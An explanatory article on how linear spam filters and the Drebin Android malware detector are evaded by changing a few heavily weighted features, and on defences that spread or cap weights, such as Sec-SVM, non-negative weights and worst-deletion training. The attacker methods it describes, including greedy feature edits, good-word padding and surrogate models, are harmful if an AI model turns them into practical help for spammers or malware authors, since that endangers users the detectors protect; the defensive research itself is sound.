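# Spreading and bounding feature weights against evasion in spam filters and Android malware detectors

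## How does a linear detector decide, and how is it evaded?

A linear detector gives a weight to every feature it looks for in a sample, such as a word in an email or a permission requested by an app. The weight is positive if the feature suggests malice and negative if it suggests the sample is benign. The detector sums the weights of the features it finds, adds a constant, and flags the sample as malicious if the total is zero or more. Many spam filters of the 2000s worked this way, as does Drebin, a 2014 Android malware detector that researchers still use as a reference point. Such detectors are fast and easy to inspect, but if a few weights are large, an attacker can get a malicious sample past them by changing only a few features. One defence, which began with spam filters and was later applied to Android malware detectors, spreads the weight over many features or caps each weight.

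### The score

On yes-or-no features the score is

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where xᵢ is 1 if the sample contains feature i and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the weight of that feature, and b is the constant. Absent features contribute nothing, so the score is just b plus the weights of whatever is present.

In a spam filter the features are mostly words. An invented filter might have b = −0.6 and weights for five words: "cheap" (1.2), "pills" (0.9), "meeting" (−0.8), "attached" (−0.5) and "thanks" (−0.3). A message with "cheap" and "pills" scores 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.5, and the filter blocks it. A message with "meeting" and "thanks" scores −1.7 and goes through.

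Real filters differ mainly in size and in where the weights come from. Naive Bayes, the most popular type of spam filter in the mid-2000s, multiplies probabilities, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. As Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), a word then gets a positive weight if it is more common in spam than in legitimate email, and a negative weight if it is less common. They also studied a maximum entropy model (also known as logistic regression), which has the same form, but training picks the weights that best separate the two classes. Both filters learned from 500,000 Hotmail messages and had almost 290,000 features. SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, is linear too, as Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) note in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*.

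### Drebin's features

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) applied the same arithmetic to Android apps. It analyzes an app without running it. Four of its eight feature sets come from the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests, and the other four come from the compiled code.

| Source | Feature set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | The phone's telephony module or GPS |
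| Manifest | Requested permissions | Permission to send SMS messages |
| Manifest | App components | The name of a background service that several variants of one malware family share |
| Manifest | Filtered intents (system messages the app listens for) | The message that the phone has finished booting |
| Code | Restricted API calls (system functions that need a permission) | The function that sends a text message |
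| Code | Used permissions | The SMS permission, if the code calls a function that needs it |
| Code | Suspicious API calls | The function that reads the device's ID |
| Code | Network addresses | The hostname of a server |

Each distinct string in these sets is one yes-or-no feature. The apps that Arp and colleagues collected contain about 545,000 such features, and the training data of a more recent benchmark, used in *DeepTrust* (2025), contains 1,461,078. A single app has very few of them. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a median of 199 strings per app among 224,965 apps from Google Play. Scoring an app therefore takes a few hundred additions, and the trained model that Arp and colleagues put on phones took up about 280 kilobytes. The whole analysis, including reading the app, took 10 seconds on average on five smartphones and 0.75 seconds on a desktop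 computer.

The sum also makes each decision easy to explain. Drebin selects the features that added the largest positive weights and inserts them into sentence templates, such as "App uses hardware feature camera." For FakeInstaller, a malware family that secretly sends expensive text messages, the two largest average contributions came from features that reflect this behavior, a call that sends SMS messages (1.12) and the permission to send them (0.84). *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) still describes Drebin's features as a standard benchmark.

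### Where Drebin's weights come from

Drebin learns its weights with a support vector machine (SVM), a method that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The SVM's training error on each app is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where f(x) is the app's score and the label y is +1 for malware and −1 for benign apps. The loss is zero when an app is on the correct side of the boundary with a score at least 1 away from zero. Otherwise, it grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. For malware, a score of 1.5 gives a loss of 0, a score of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7 even though the detector catches the app, and a score of −0.6 gives a loss of 1.6.

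Training then looks for the w and b that minimise

½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

in which the sum runs over all the training apps. The first term is the regulariser, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. It keeps the detector from fitting accidents of the training data. The number C sets how much the mistakes count against that penalty. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write Drebin's objective in this form. The penalty makes large weights expensive, but it puts no ceiling on any of them: in the DroidKungFu family, a single feature contributed 2.02 to the score on average.

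After training, the operator can move the threshold, which amounts to changing b. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign apps. The false positive rate is the share of benign samples that the detector flags, and a detection rate means little without it. Drebin caught 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Arp and colleagues considered one false alarm per hundred installed apps acceptable because the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012.

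Fixing the false positive rate also matters when comparing detectors under attack, because the threshold determines how far a malicious sample's score must fall to evade detection. Lowd and Meek set their spam filters to a rate of 10%, partly because the volunteers who labelled the mail made errors. The filters were easier to evade at 5%. Later work on malware and spam has often used 1%.

### The fewest changes that work

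To evade a detector, an attacker alters a malicious sample until its score drops below zero. In sparse evasion, the attacker tries to change as few features as possible. The score falls only when the attacker removes a feature with a positive weight or adds one with a negative weight, and each such change lowers it by the absolute value of that feature's weight.

A spammer can get the earlier spam message, which scored 1.5, past the filter with two changes. Removing "cheap" gives the largest reduction, bringing the score to 0.3, and removing "pills" gives the next largest, bringing it to −0.6. A spammer who wants to keep the sales pitch intact and only add words needs three changes. Adding "meeting" brings the score to 0.7, "attached" to 0.2 and "thanks" to −0.1.

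This greedy order, largest reduction first, gives the minimum number of changes needed for evasion. The reductions available for a given sample, sorted from largest to smallest, are r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ r₃ and so on. Because the score is a sum, each change lowers it by the same amount whatever else the attacker has changed, so a set of k changes lowers it by the total of their reductions. That total is at most r₁ + … + r_k, the sum of the k largest reductions. If the changes with the k largest reductions leave the score at zero or above, every other choice of k changes does too. The minimum number of changes is therefore the smallest k for which r₁ + … + r_k is greater than f(x). An attacker limited to k changes can use the same order to lower the score as far as possible.

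The argument holds only if every change takes the same effort. Suppose an attacker has to lower a score by more than 2.9, and one change lowers it by 2 for 1 unit of effort, while another lowers it by 3 for 2 units. The first change lowers the score more per unit of effort, but it isn't enough alone, so the attacker spends the least effort by making only the second. The argument also assumes that the attacker can make each change separately, which isn't always possible in real apps.

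If both conditions hold, Drebin is very easy to evade. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that a worst-case attack on the feature list evaded Drebin every time, changing an average of 1.0 features.

Arp and colleagues had warned that an attacker might lower a malicious app's Drebin score by adding benign features to the app. Summing feature weights also caused some of Drebin's errors when no attacker was involved. Many of the benign apps that it wrongly flagged used SMS functions and had very few benign features to offset them.

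### Adding, removing and real objects

Spammers can insert words typical of legitimate mail, or misspell a telltale word ("che4p") so that the filter no longer recognises it, although too many misspellings make a message unreadable. Malware authors have less freedom because the program has to keep working.

For malware writers, adding features is usually safer than removing them. An extra permission in an Android manifest doesn't interfere with anything the app already does, and an app can contain code that never runs. Removing a permission disables whatever depended on it. Hiding a call to a system function means encrypting it, which can introduce new calls that look suspicious, and a small error can make Android shut the app down. Demontis and colleagues discuss these cases in their Android study and let their simulated attacker add any feature but remove features only from the code. Similarly,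 an attacker can easily insert keywords into a malicious PDF but can't easily remove existing ones without breaking the file. Herzog and colleagues point out that attacks on malware detectors therefore often only add features.

Adding code has limits too. A detector could ignore code that the app can never reach, and the attacker would then have to edit code that does run, where every insertion might disrupt the program. Demontis and colleagues conclude that attacks that need many changes may be very difficult in practice. This matters because forcing the attacker to make more changes helps only if additional changes are hard to make.

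Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of attack. A feature-space attack edits the list of zeros and ones directly, without checking that an app with exactly those features could exist. Herzog and colleagues treat its success as a theoretical upper bound. A problem-space attack alters the real object. Its edits must be possible to make, preserve what the malware does, look plausible and survive any preprocessing by the defender.

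Real edits also tend to change more than one feature. For example, an app that requests permission to use SMS automatically gets the telephony hardware feature too. These unintended changes are called side-effect features, and they can raise or lower the score. The greedy argument assumes that each feature can be changed separately. Side effects break that assumption, so the minimum in feature space may not be achievable with a working app. Whether attackers can still get close to it has to be tested experimentally.

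### What the attacker knows

To rank the changes, an attacker needs the weights or some estimate of them. The literature separates several levels of knowledge.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the trained weights and can follow the greedy order exactly. Demontis and colleagues call this perfect knowledge. They think it is unlikely in practice and use it as a worst case to compare with the other results.

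An attacker who doesn't know the weights but knows the features and the learning method can gather similar data and train a substitute, or surrogate, detector. The surrogate can be trained on less data than the real detector. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, for example, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained their surrogate on 500 emails and the real filter on 2,500. Because the two detectors won't agree exactly, the real one may well catch a sample that only just passes the surrogate. The attacker therefore uses the whole budget of changes to push the surrogate's score as far below the boundary as possible.

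An attacker who knows only the features can imitate benign samples, which Demontis and colleagues call mimicry. The attacker estimates each feature's weight as the share of malware that has the feature minus the share of benign apps that have it, and so starts by adding features that are common in benign apps and rare in malware.

A black-box attacker submits samples to the detector and observes its output. Some studies assume the output includes the score, while others assume it is only the verdict. The verdict-only assumption is older and goes back to research on spam filters.

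### Good words

By the early 2000s spammers were padding their messages with unrelated words and paragraphs to make them look legitimate. In *Good Word Attacks*, Lowd and Meek measured how well this works by counting how many added words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past a filter.

Simple padding worked poorly. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them, and it took roughly 850 to 2,100 common English words to evade a filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cited this result in questioning whether padding worked. Padding was more effective with words that are frequent in ordinary English text but rare in spam. Only 112 to 735 of these were needed, depending on the filter and the collection of English text, and finding them took no test messages. With the best collection for each filter,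 it took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Using test messages reduced the number much further.

| How the attacker found the words | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists only | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Queries, taking the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Queries, searching for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

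*Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek (2005), develops a general theory of how much effort an attack takes. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can ask for the classifier's verdict on others. The attacker tries to find an accepted message that is as few changes as possible from the spam they would like to send, where each added or obfuscated word counts as one change.

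One might expect the attacker to have to reconstruct the weights first. For yes-or-no features that can be hopeless: Lowd and Meek proved that just finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. But the attacker doesn't need the weights. Lowd and Meek also proved that a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem always suffices to find a message that costs at most twice the minimum. Their procedure starts from the accepted message and keeps shortening its list of differences from the spam, either by dropping one or by putting a single new change in place of two old ones. If some accepted message had fewer than half as many changes, its most helpful change would have to be worth more than the two least helpful changes in the current list together, so a further replacement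 would still be possible. (For features with continuous values, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) later reduced the number of queries and extended the approach to a broader family of classifiers.)

On the Hotmail filters, the procedure did better than its guarantee. Lowd and Meek compared its results with the true minimum, which they computed using the greedy order. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median result was 14% above the minimum for naive Bayes and 17% above it for maximum entropy, and no result was more than 50% above it. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the search could not start because swapping words in the message body revealed no feature that mattered. The reported results exclude those runs.

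When the search could start, disguising a message took a median of 23 changes against naive Bayes and only 10 against maximum entropy, even though maximum entropy was more accurate, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same false positive rate. Lowd and Meek attributed the difference in the number of changes to the filters' weights. They had rescaled both filters so that a total weight of −1 was just enough to get the median blocked message through. On that scale, the most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, where one word could therefore supply almost two thirds of the required total.

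## Why should spreading the weight make evasion harder?

If no weight is large, no single change can lower the score by much, so sparse evasion takes more changes. How many more depends on the largest weight and on the malware's score, which may fall when a defender caps the weights.

### The basic guarantee

Let k now be the largest absolute weight in the detector, and let K be the number of features the attacker changes. Each change lowers the score by at most k, so K changes lower it by at most K·k. To get below zero, the attacker has to lower the score by more than f(x), so evasion requires

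K > f(x) / k

This holds for additions and removals alike, and even for an attacker who knows every weight.

Suppose a malicious app has a score of 2.0, and the detector gives a weight of −2.5 to a benign feature that the app lacks. Adding that feature lowers the score to −0.5, and the app gets through. A second detector gives the app the same score but keeps every weight between −0.25 and 0.25. Eight changes can lower the score only to zero, which the detector still flags, so the attacker needs at least nine.

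The malware may not get the same score from both detectors, because its score is a sum of weights and a cap can shrink it. If the cap lowers the score to 0.5, three changes are enough to evade detection. Dividing all of the first detector's weights and its constant by ten would not make evasion any harder, because its decisions would stay the same.

| Detector | Malware's score | Largest absolute weight | Fewest changes the bound allows |
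|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Capped, score unchanged | 2.0 | 0.25 | 9 |
| Capped, score reduced | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Uneven, everything divided by ten | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 |

The difficulty of evasion therefore depends on the score relative to the cap. The SVM's hinge loss helps because it penalises any malicious training sample that scores below 1. A malicious training sample with zero loss under a cap of 0.25 scores at least 1, so evasion takes at least five changes, as long as the operator doesn't raise the threshold afterwards.

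Under a low cap, an app needs many suspicious features to get a high score. If the constant b is zero or negative, an app with n suspicious features scores at most n·k, so an app with score f(x) must have at least f(x)/k of them. With a cap of 0.25, for example, an app that scores 2.0 must have at least eight. This is why Demontis and colleagues, in their Android study, describe a secure detector as one that relies on many, possibly redundant, features.

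In measurements of three detectors, the largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 for Drebin's SVM and 1 for an averaged SVM, a linear detector made by averaging many SVMs trained on random parts of the data and features. It averaged 0.5 for Sec-SVM, a variant of Drebin's SVM whose training keeps every weight between fixed limits. By the bound, an app that scores 2.0 would need at least one change to evade Drebin's SVM, three to evade the averaged SVM and five to evade Sec-SVM. But the detectors may score the same app differently, so their largest weights alone don't show which is hardest to evade.

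The bound also applies to the number of features changed, not the number of edits an attacker makes to a real app. One edit can change several features through side effects, so the attacker may need far fewer edits than feature changes. For example, a single edit that adds ten features of weight −0.25 lowers the score by 2.5, as much as the one heavy feature did.

### Sensitivity and evenness

To compare detectors whose weights are on different scales, Demontis and colleagues divide the whole score by the sum of the absolute weights. This leaves every decision unchanged. In the usual notation, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖∞ is the largest of them, so after the division ‖w‖₁ = 1. With the absolute weights sorted from largest to smallest as |w_(1)|, |w_(2)| and so on, an attack that turns x into x′ by changing K features satisfies

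(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (|w_(1)| + … + |w_(K)|) / K ≤ ‖w‖∞

The left side is the detector's sensitivity, the average drop in score per changed feature. The middle is the average of the K largest absolute weights, and the sensitivity reaches it only if the attacker can make all K of the most useful changes. The right side is the largest absolute weight. It ranges from 1/d, when all d features have equal absolute weights, to 1, when a single feature has all the weight.

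A detector with uneven weights is weak against an attacker who changes only the most heavily weighted features. Suppose five features have absolute weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Changing the first can lower the score by 0.6, changing the first two by an average of 0.35 each, and changing all five by an average of 0.2 each. With five equal weights of 0.2, each change can lower the score by only 0.2. Spreading the weight therefore limits what an attacker can achieve by changing a few features, though not what they can achieve by changing all of them.

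In their study of sparsity, Demontis and colleagues turn this into a measure of evenness:

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞)

E is 1 when all the absolute weights are equal and 1/d when only one weight is nonzero. For the five-word spam filter invented earlier, it is 3.7 / (5 × 1.2), or about 0.62. If the weights are scaled so that their absolute values sum to one, the largest absolute weight is 1/(dE), so a higher E lowers the upper bound on the sensitivity.

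The weights in real detectors are far from even. The Android study used 10,000 features, so an equal share for each would be 0.01% of the total absolute weight. Among the features that white-box attacks changed most often, the heaviest held 0.25% of the total in Drebin's SVM and 0.04% in Sec-SVM.

Demontis and colleagues point out that if all the absolute weights were equal, it wouldn't matter which features the attacker changed, as long as each change went in the right direction. Knowing the exact weights then wouldn't help the attacker. The best attack would be no better than an average one, but equal weights wouldn't make an average attack any less effective.

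E is only a rough guide to security. It doesn't account for the malware's score or the constant b, so it can't reveal the trap described above. It also depends on how many features the defender counts, so adding 10,000 zero-weight features to a detector that has 10,000 would halve E without affecting any attack. And it treats positive and negative weights alike, which matters when the attacker can only add features.

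### Regularisation as training against noise

One way to get the small maximum weights that the bound favours is to train with a regulariser that penalises the largest weight. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) gave the theoretical case for this in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, where they proved that training an SVM with a penalty on the size of the weights is the same as training it without the penalty on data that an adversary has corrupted as harmfully as possible.

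In their setting, the adversary subtracts noise δᵢ from each training sample xᵢ. The sizes of all the δᵢ together may not exceed a budget c. If no linear detector separates the training data perfectly, then for every choice of w and b

max Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) = c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where the maximum on the left is over all the noise the budget allows. The left side is the worst hinge loss the noise can cause. The right side is the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty. Since the two are equal for every detector, minimising one minimises the other.

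The proof has two steps. First, a unit of noise can change a sample's score by at most ‖w‖, and the hinge loss grows no faster than the score moves in the wrong direction, so a budget of c adds at most c‖w‖ to the total loss. Second, the noise can reach this bound. Because the data aren't separable, every detector misclassifies at least one training sample. That sample's loss grows by exactly as much as its score moves in the wrong direction, so spending the whole budget on it adds exactly c‖w‖. If the data are separable, the second step can fail, but the right side is still an upper bound on the worst loss.

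### Matching the penalty to the noise

The theorem uses two different ways of measuring size, one for the noise and one for the weights. They are dual norms. The dual of a norm ‖·‖ is defined as

‖w‖* = the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

In other words, it is the most that one unit of noise can change the score. With two features and weights of 3 and −4, the answer depends on how one measures a unit:

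| What the budget limits to 1 | Most harmful use of it | Change in score | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes (ℓ₁) | All of it on the second feature | 4 | Largest absolute weight (ℓ∞) |
| Euclidean length of the change (ℓ₂) | 0.6 on the first, 0.8 on the second | 5 | Euclidean length of the weights (ℓ₂) |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 1 on each feature | 7 | Sum of the absolute weights (ℓ₁) |

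For yes-or-no features, the sum of the absolute changes is the number of features changed. Limiting how many features an attacker can change therefore corresponds to penalizing the largest absolute weight. This penalty pushes the weights towards equal size.

Drebin's SVM penalises the squared Euclidean length of the weights. Squaring only changes how the trade-off constant is set, so this amounts to training against noise with a limited Euclidean length. Such noise typically changes every feature a little. On an image it would look like a slight blur, while sparse noise would ruin a few pixels. Demontis and colleagues argue in both studies that evasion is sparse and that the ℓ∞ penalty is therefore the right one, which could be tested by comparing penalties in experiments. Sec-SVM keeps Drebin's penalty and adds fixed limits on the weights, which Demontis and colleagues consider essentially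 equivalent to adding an ℓ∞ penalty.

### How far the theorem reaches

The noise in the theorem differs from a real attacker's changes in several ways, and the most important is that all the training samples share one limit on the total noise. Real attackers each alter their own malware, and one attacker's changes don't reduce how many another can make. Earlier robust methods gave each sample its own limit, but Xu and colleagues considered them too conservative. With m training samples, separate limits could make the total noise m times as large, and the penalty too.

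For evasion, though, a separate budget is the more natural assumption. If the noise could make K units of change to each malicious sample, the sample's worst loss would be

max(0, 1 − f(x) + K‖w‖∞)

This loss is zero only if f(x) is at least 1 + K‖w‖∞. A sample that meets this condition has f(x)/k greater than K, so K changes can't evade the detector. Training against separate budgets would therefore act directly on the ratio in the basic guarantee. The penalty in the theorem acts only on the cap, and the ordinary hinge loss stops decreasing once a malware sample's score reaches 1.

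The proof also shows that the worst noise can be useless to an attacker. It can put the whole budget on a malicious sample that the detector already misses. Lowering that sample's score further increases the hinge loss but doesn't change the detector's decision.

The noise also differs from a real attack in that it can set a yes-or-no feature to 0.3 or change a single feature by nine units. Suppose one benign feature has a weight of −2.5 and all the others have weights of −0.25. Nine units of noise on the heavy feature lower the score by 22.5. An attacker who adds that feature and eight others lowers it by 2.5 + 8 × 0.25 = 4.5. In this respect the theorem covers an adversary much stronger than the real one. If the noise could change each feature by at most 1 and all features by at most K in total, the matching penalty would be the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which also appears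 in the sensitivity inequality.

*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) later generalised this result to every distribution that can be made from the training data by moving samples a limited average distance. For regression with fixed labels, the penalty again equals the dual norm of the weights if the features can take any value. A similar restriction applies, because the exact problem contains extra terms when the features have a limited range.

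Finally, the theorem requires the noise to be symmetric, meaning that any change it can make in one direction, it can also make in the opposite direction. The noise may also alter benign samples to make them look malicious. Malware authors have no reason to do that, and many of them can add features but not remove them. Xu and colleagues mention spammers as a reason to study robustness, but they link the success of ordinary norm penalties to noise that is "neutral rather than adversarial", and they recommend deriving the penalty from the disturbance one expects. The theorem therefore supports using an ℓ∞ penalty against sparse changes, but the guarantee of how many changes a given piece of malware will need comes from f(x)/k, not from the theorem.

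### Attackers who only add features

Adding a feature lowers the score only if the feature's weight is negative. An attacker who can only add features therefore cannot exploit the positive weights, although they affect the malware's starting score. The k in the basic guarantee can then be the size of the most negative weight, however large the positive weights are. This also eases the trap, because the defender can cap the negative weights and leave the positive ones large enough to keep malware scores high.

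Two invented detectors with ten features each show how much this matters:

- The first has one weight of 2.5, nine of −0.25, and a constant of −0.5. Malware with only the heavy suspicious feature scores 2.0, and the attacker has to add all nine benign features to evade detection.
- The second has one weight of −2.5, nine of 0.25, and a constant of −0.25. Malware with all nine suspicious features also scores 2.0, but adding the one benign feature is enough.

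Both detectors have an E of 0.19. If the attacker could remove features too, the first would be as weak as the second, because removing its heavy feature would bring the score to −0.5.

Demontis and colleagues encountered this problem with E in tests on malicious PDF files, where their simulated attacker could only increase feature values. One detector was more secure than a standard SVM despite having a lower E. They explained that E counts every kind of change and suggested using other measures for specific kinds of attack. In their Android study, the weight limits they selected for Sec-SVM were tighter for benign features than for malicious ones. White-box attackers who could both add and remove features therefore tended to remove suspicious ones rather than add benign ones.

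A tight cap on the negative weights only delays an attacker who can keep adding benign features. If 1,000 benign features have a weight of −0.25 each, adding them all lowers the score by 250. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) argues that defences which assume small changes don't suit malware. An altered bank logo in a phishing email has to look genuine to the recipient, which limits how much the attacker can change it. Nobody looks at the contents of a malicious program, so its author can change as much as they like as long as it still works.

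The most extreme one-sided cap allows no negative weights, so adding features can't lower the score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on two public collections of email. They trained logistic regression filters on the 10,000 most common words and assumed the attacker knew all the weights. Adding seven words got every spam message past the ordinary filter on the 2006 collection, and four words were enough on the 2007 collection. With non-negative weights, no added word helped, so the spammer would have had to remove or disguise words instead.

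Fleshman and colleagues also used these filters to dispute Demontis and colleagues' view that sparsity and security conflict. Training had set the weights of all the good words to zero, so the filters were sparse, and adding words could not help a message evade them. The conflict arises when the attacker can also remove features, because a sparse detector depends on a few suspicious features that the attacker may be able to hide.

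This immunity makes detectors less accurate when there is no attack, because evidence that a sample is benign can no longer count in its favour. In the email tests, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 one. Herzog and colleagues also found a drop on Android, measured by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Drebin scored 30.5, Sec-SVM 26.9, and Drebin with non-negative weights 23.6. But when a white-box attacker could insert up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps, all the malware that Drebin and Sec-SVM had caught got past them, while none got past the non-negative version.

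Gimenez and colleagues proved more generally that if an attacker's changes can only increase the features, and the detector's score never falls when features increase, then no number of changes can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. They also proved a converse, that any detector that is robust in this sense can be rewritten as a transformation of the features followed by a score that never falls as the transformed features increase. The transformation can be complicated, so a robust detector need not be linear with non-negative weights. A linear detector can even have some negative weights and still withstand unlimited additions, but only if every flagged sample would stay flagged after gaining all the benign features it lacks.

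## How were weights spread in spam filters?

The earliest defences, published between 2006 and 2010, kept both good and bad words in the filter but were designed to stop it from relying on just a few of them. One approach trains the filter to withstand the most harmful deletion of a fixed number of words. Another trains many filters on random parts of the data and averages their weights. Researchers tested both in simulations by editing the word lists of stored emails, mostly from 2007 or earlier, and did not send altered spam through a working filter.

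### Why ordinary training neglects some words

Suppose a training set has 100 legitimate emails that contain neither "pills" nor "pharmacy", 90 spam emails that contain both, and 10 spam emails that contain only "pills". With C = 1, an SVM trained on these two words gives "pills" a weight of 2 and "pharmacy" a weight of 0, and sets the constant to −1. All the spam then scores 1 and all the legitimate mail scores −1, so the hinge loss is zero. "Pharmacy" appears in 90% of the spam and in no legitimate mail, but moving weight onto it would leave the 10 "pills"-only emails with scores below 1. A spammer can get any of the spam emails past the filter by misspelling "pills".

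The SVM's regulariser spreads weight between words that always occur together. If all 100 spam emails contained two such words, each word would get a weight of 1, because the penalty for two weights of 1 is half the penalty for one weight of 2. But ten messages that contain "pills" without the other word are enough to move all the weight onto "pills".

Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, call this effect weight undertraining. They demonstrated it with logistic regression on artificial data. Ten weak features together determined how likely each label was, and an eleventh feature was a multiple of their sum plus a little noise, so it held no information that the other ten lacked. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, then removed the eleventh feature from the test data. Accuracy stayed the same if that feature was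 only weakly informative, but fell sharply if it was highly informative, even though the ten weak features still held the same information.

They also recount a case from early research on self-driving vehicles, in which a neural network learned to drive along a dirt road that always had a ditch on the right. When the vehicle turned around and the ditch was on the left, it swerved from side to side. The network had relied on the ditch instead of the edges of the road, which were harder to detect.

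### Training against the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treat training as a game between the filter's designer and an opponent. The designer chooses the weights, and the opponent then deletes K features from each training message by setting them to zero, much as a spammer hides telltale words by misspelling them. The designer wants the weights that perform best against the most harmful deletions.

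For given weights, those deletions are easy to find. Feature j contributes yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ towards the correct verdict on message i, so the opponent deletes the K features with the largest contributions. If sᵢ is the sum of those contributions, training minimises

½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + sᵢ)

This is the SVM objective with sᵢ added to each message's loss. It resembles the earlier loss for separate budgets, which added K times the largest absolute weight, but it is less pessimistic because it counts only features the message contains, and each only once.

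The difficulty is that sᵢ is itself a maximum over every possible choice of K features, and listing all the choices would take far too long. Globerson and Roweis get around this in two steps. They first let the opponent delete fractions of features. This gives the opponent no advantage, because a linear function over these fractions always has a maximum at which each feature is either fully deleted or untouched. They then use linear programming duality to replace the maximum with an equivalent minimum:

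sᵢ = min (K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ), where vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ for every feature j

One can think of zᵢ as a base amount counted for each deletion and vᵢⱼ as the amount by which a feature's contribution exceeds it. If a message has contributions of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 and K is 2, a base amount of 0.9 and an excess of 0.3 for the first feature give the smallest total, 2 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which equals the sum of the two largest contributions, 1.2 + 0.9. Since every part of the problem is now a minimisation, a standard solver can find the weights and these amounts together as one quadratic program.

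In the example with two words and K = 1, this training gives both "pills" and "pharmacy" a weight of 2 and leaves the constant at −1. Spam with both words scores 3 and still scores 1 after the spammer removes either word.

The method requires a lot of computation because its optimization problem has a separate variable for every feature of every message. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for thousands of messages and thousands of features. Lowd and Meek's Hotmail data would require about 145 billion variables. A variant in which the opponent must delete the same features from every message is less pessimistic but even harder to solve. The only practical method Globerson and Roweis give for this variant is to try every set of K features, and they often needed K around ten. With 57 features, there are about 43 billion sets of ten.

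They ran two small spam tests. One used SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, and the other used 5,000 emails described by 185 terms, from the mailbox of one of the two researchers. In each test they trained on only 50 emails and tested on 300, removing up to 50 features. On SpamBase, their method made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even when they removed nothing, perhaps because the SVM had overfitted such a small training set. On the private mailbox, their method did better than the SVM until they had removed about 20 features. Beyond that, both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class.

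These tests are weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a real attacker. Globerson and Roweis trained against the worst deletions but tested on random ones. They also chose K using a separate set of 200 emails with the same deletions as the test set, so the defender in effect knew how strong the attack would be. They didn't test added words, though the training might help there too, because the opponent also deletes good words from legitimate training mail, which discourages the filter from relying on any one of them.

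### Averaging filters trained on random words

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed a simpler method, which they took from Sutton and colleagues' work on language. It has three steps:

1. Draw L random subsets of the features.
2. Train a linear filter on each subset, using all the training messages but setting the other features to zero.
3. Average the L filters' weights and constants, counting a weight as zero wherever the filter didn't have that feature.

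Because each filter's score is a sum, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the weights. The result is a single linear filter that takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one, although training takes L times as many runs. Ordinary training could in principle choose the same weights, as Sutton and colleagues point out for their own version. It doesn't because its objective doesn't reward spreading weight over redundant words.

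In the two-word example, suppose each filter uses only one of the words, chosen at random. The filters that use "pills" give it a weight of 2. Those that use "pharmacy" miss the ten messages that contain only "pills", but they give "pharmacy" a weight of 2 to catch the other 90. The constant is −1 in both cases. If half the filters use each word, each word's weight averages 1 across all the filters.

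| Training | Weight of "pills" | Weight of "pharmacy" | Score with both words | Score with only "pills" | Score with only "pharmacy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Against the worst deletion of one word | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of one-word filters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a spammer removes "pills" from a message that had both words, the ordinary SVM gives it −1, the same score as legitimate mail, so no threshold can separate the two. The averaged filter gives it 0, which is on the boundary. The operator can raise the constant by 0.5 without flagging any legitimate training mail. The message then scores 0.5, and the filter catches it.

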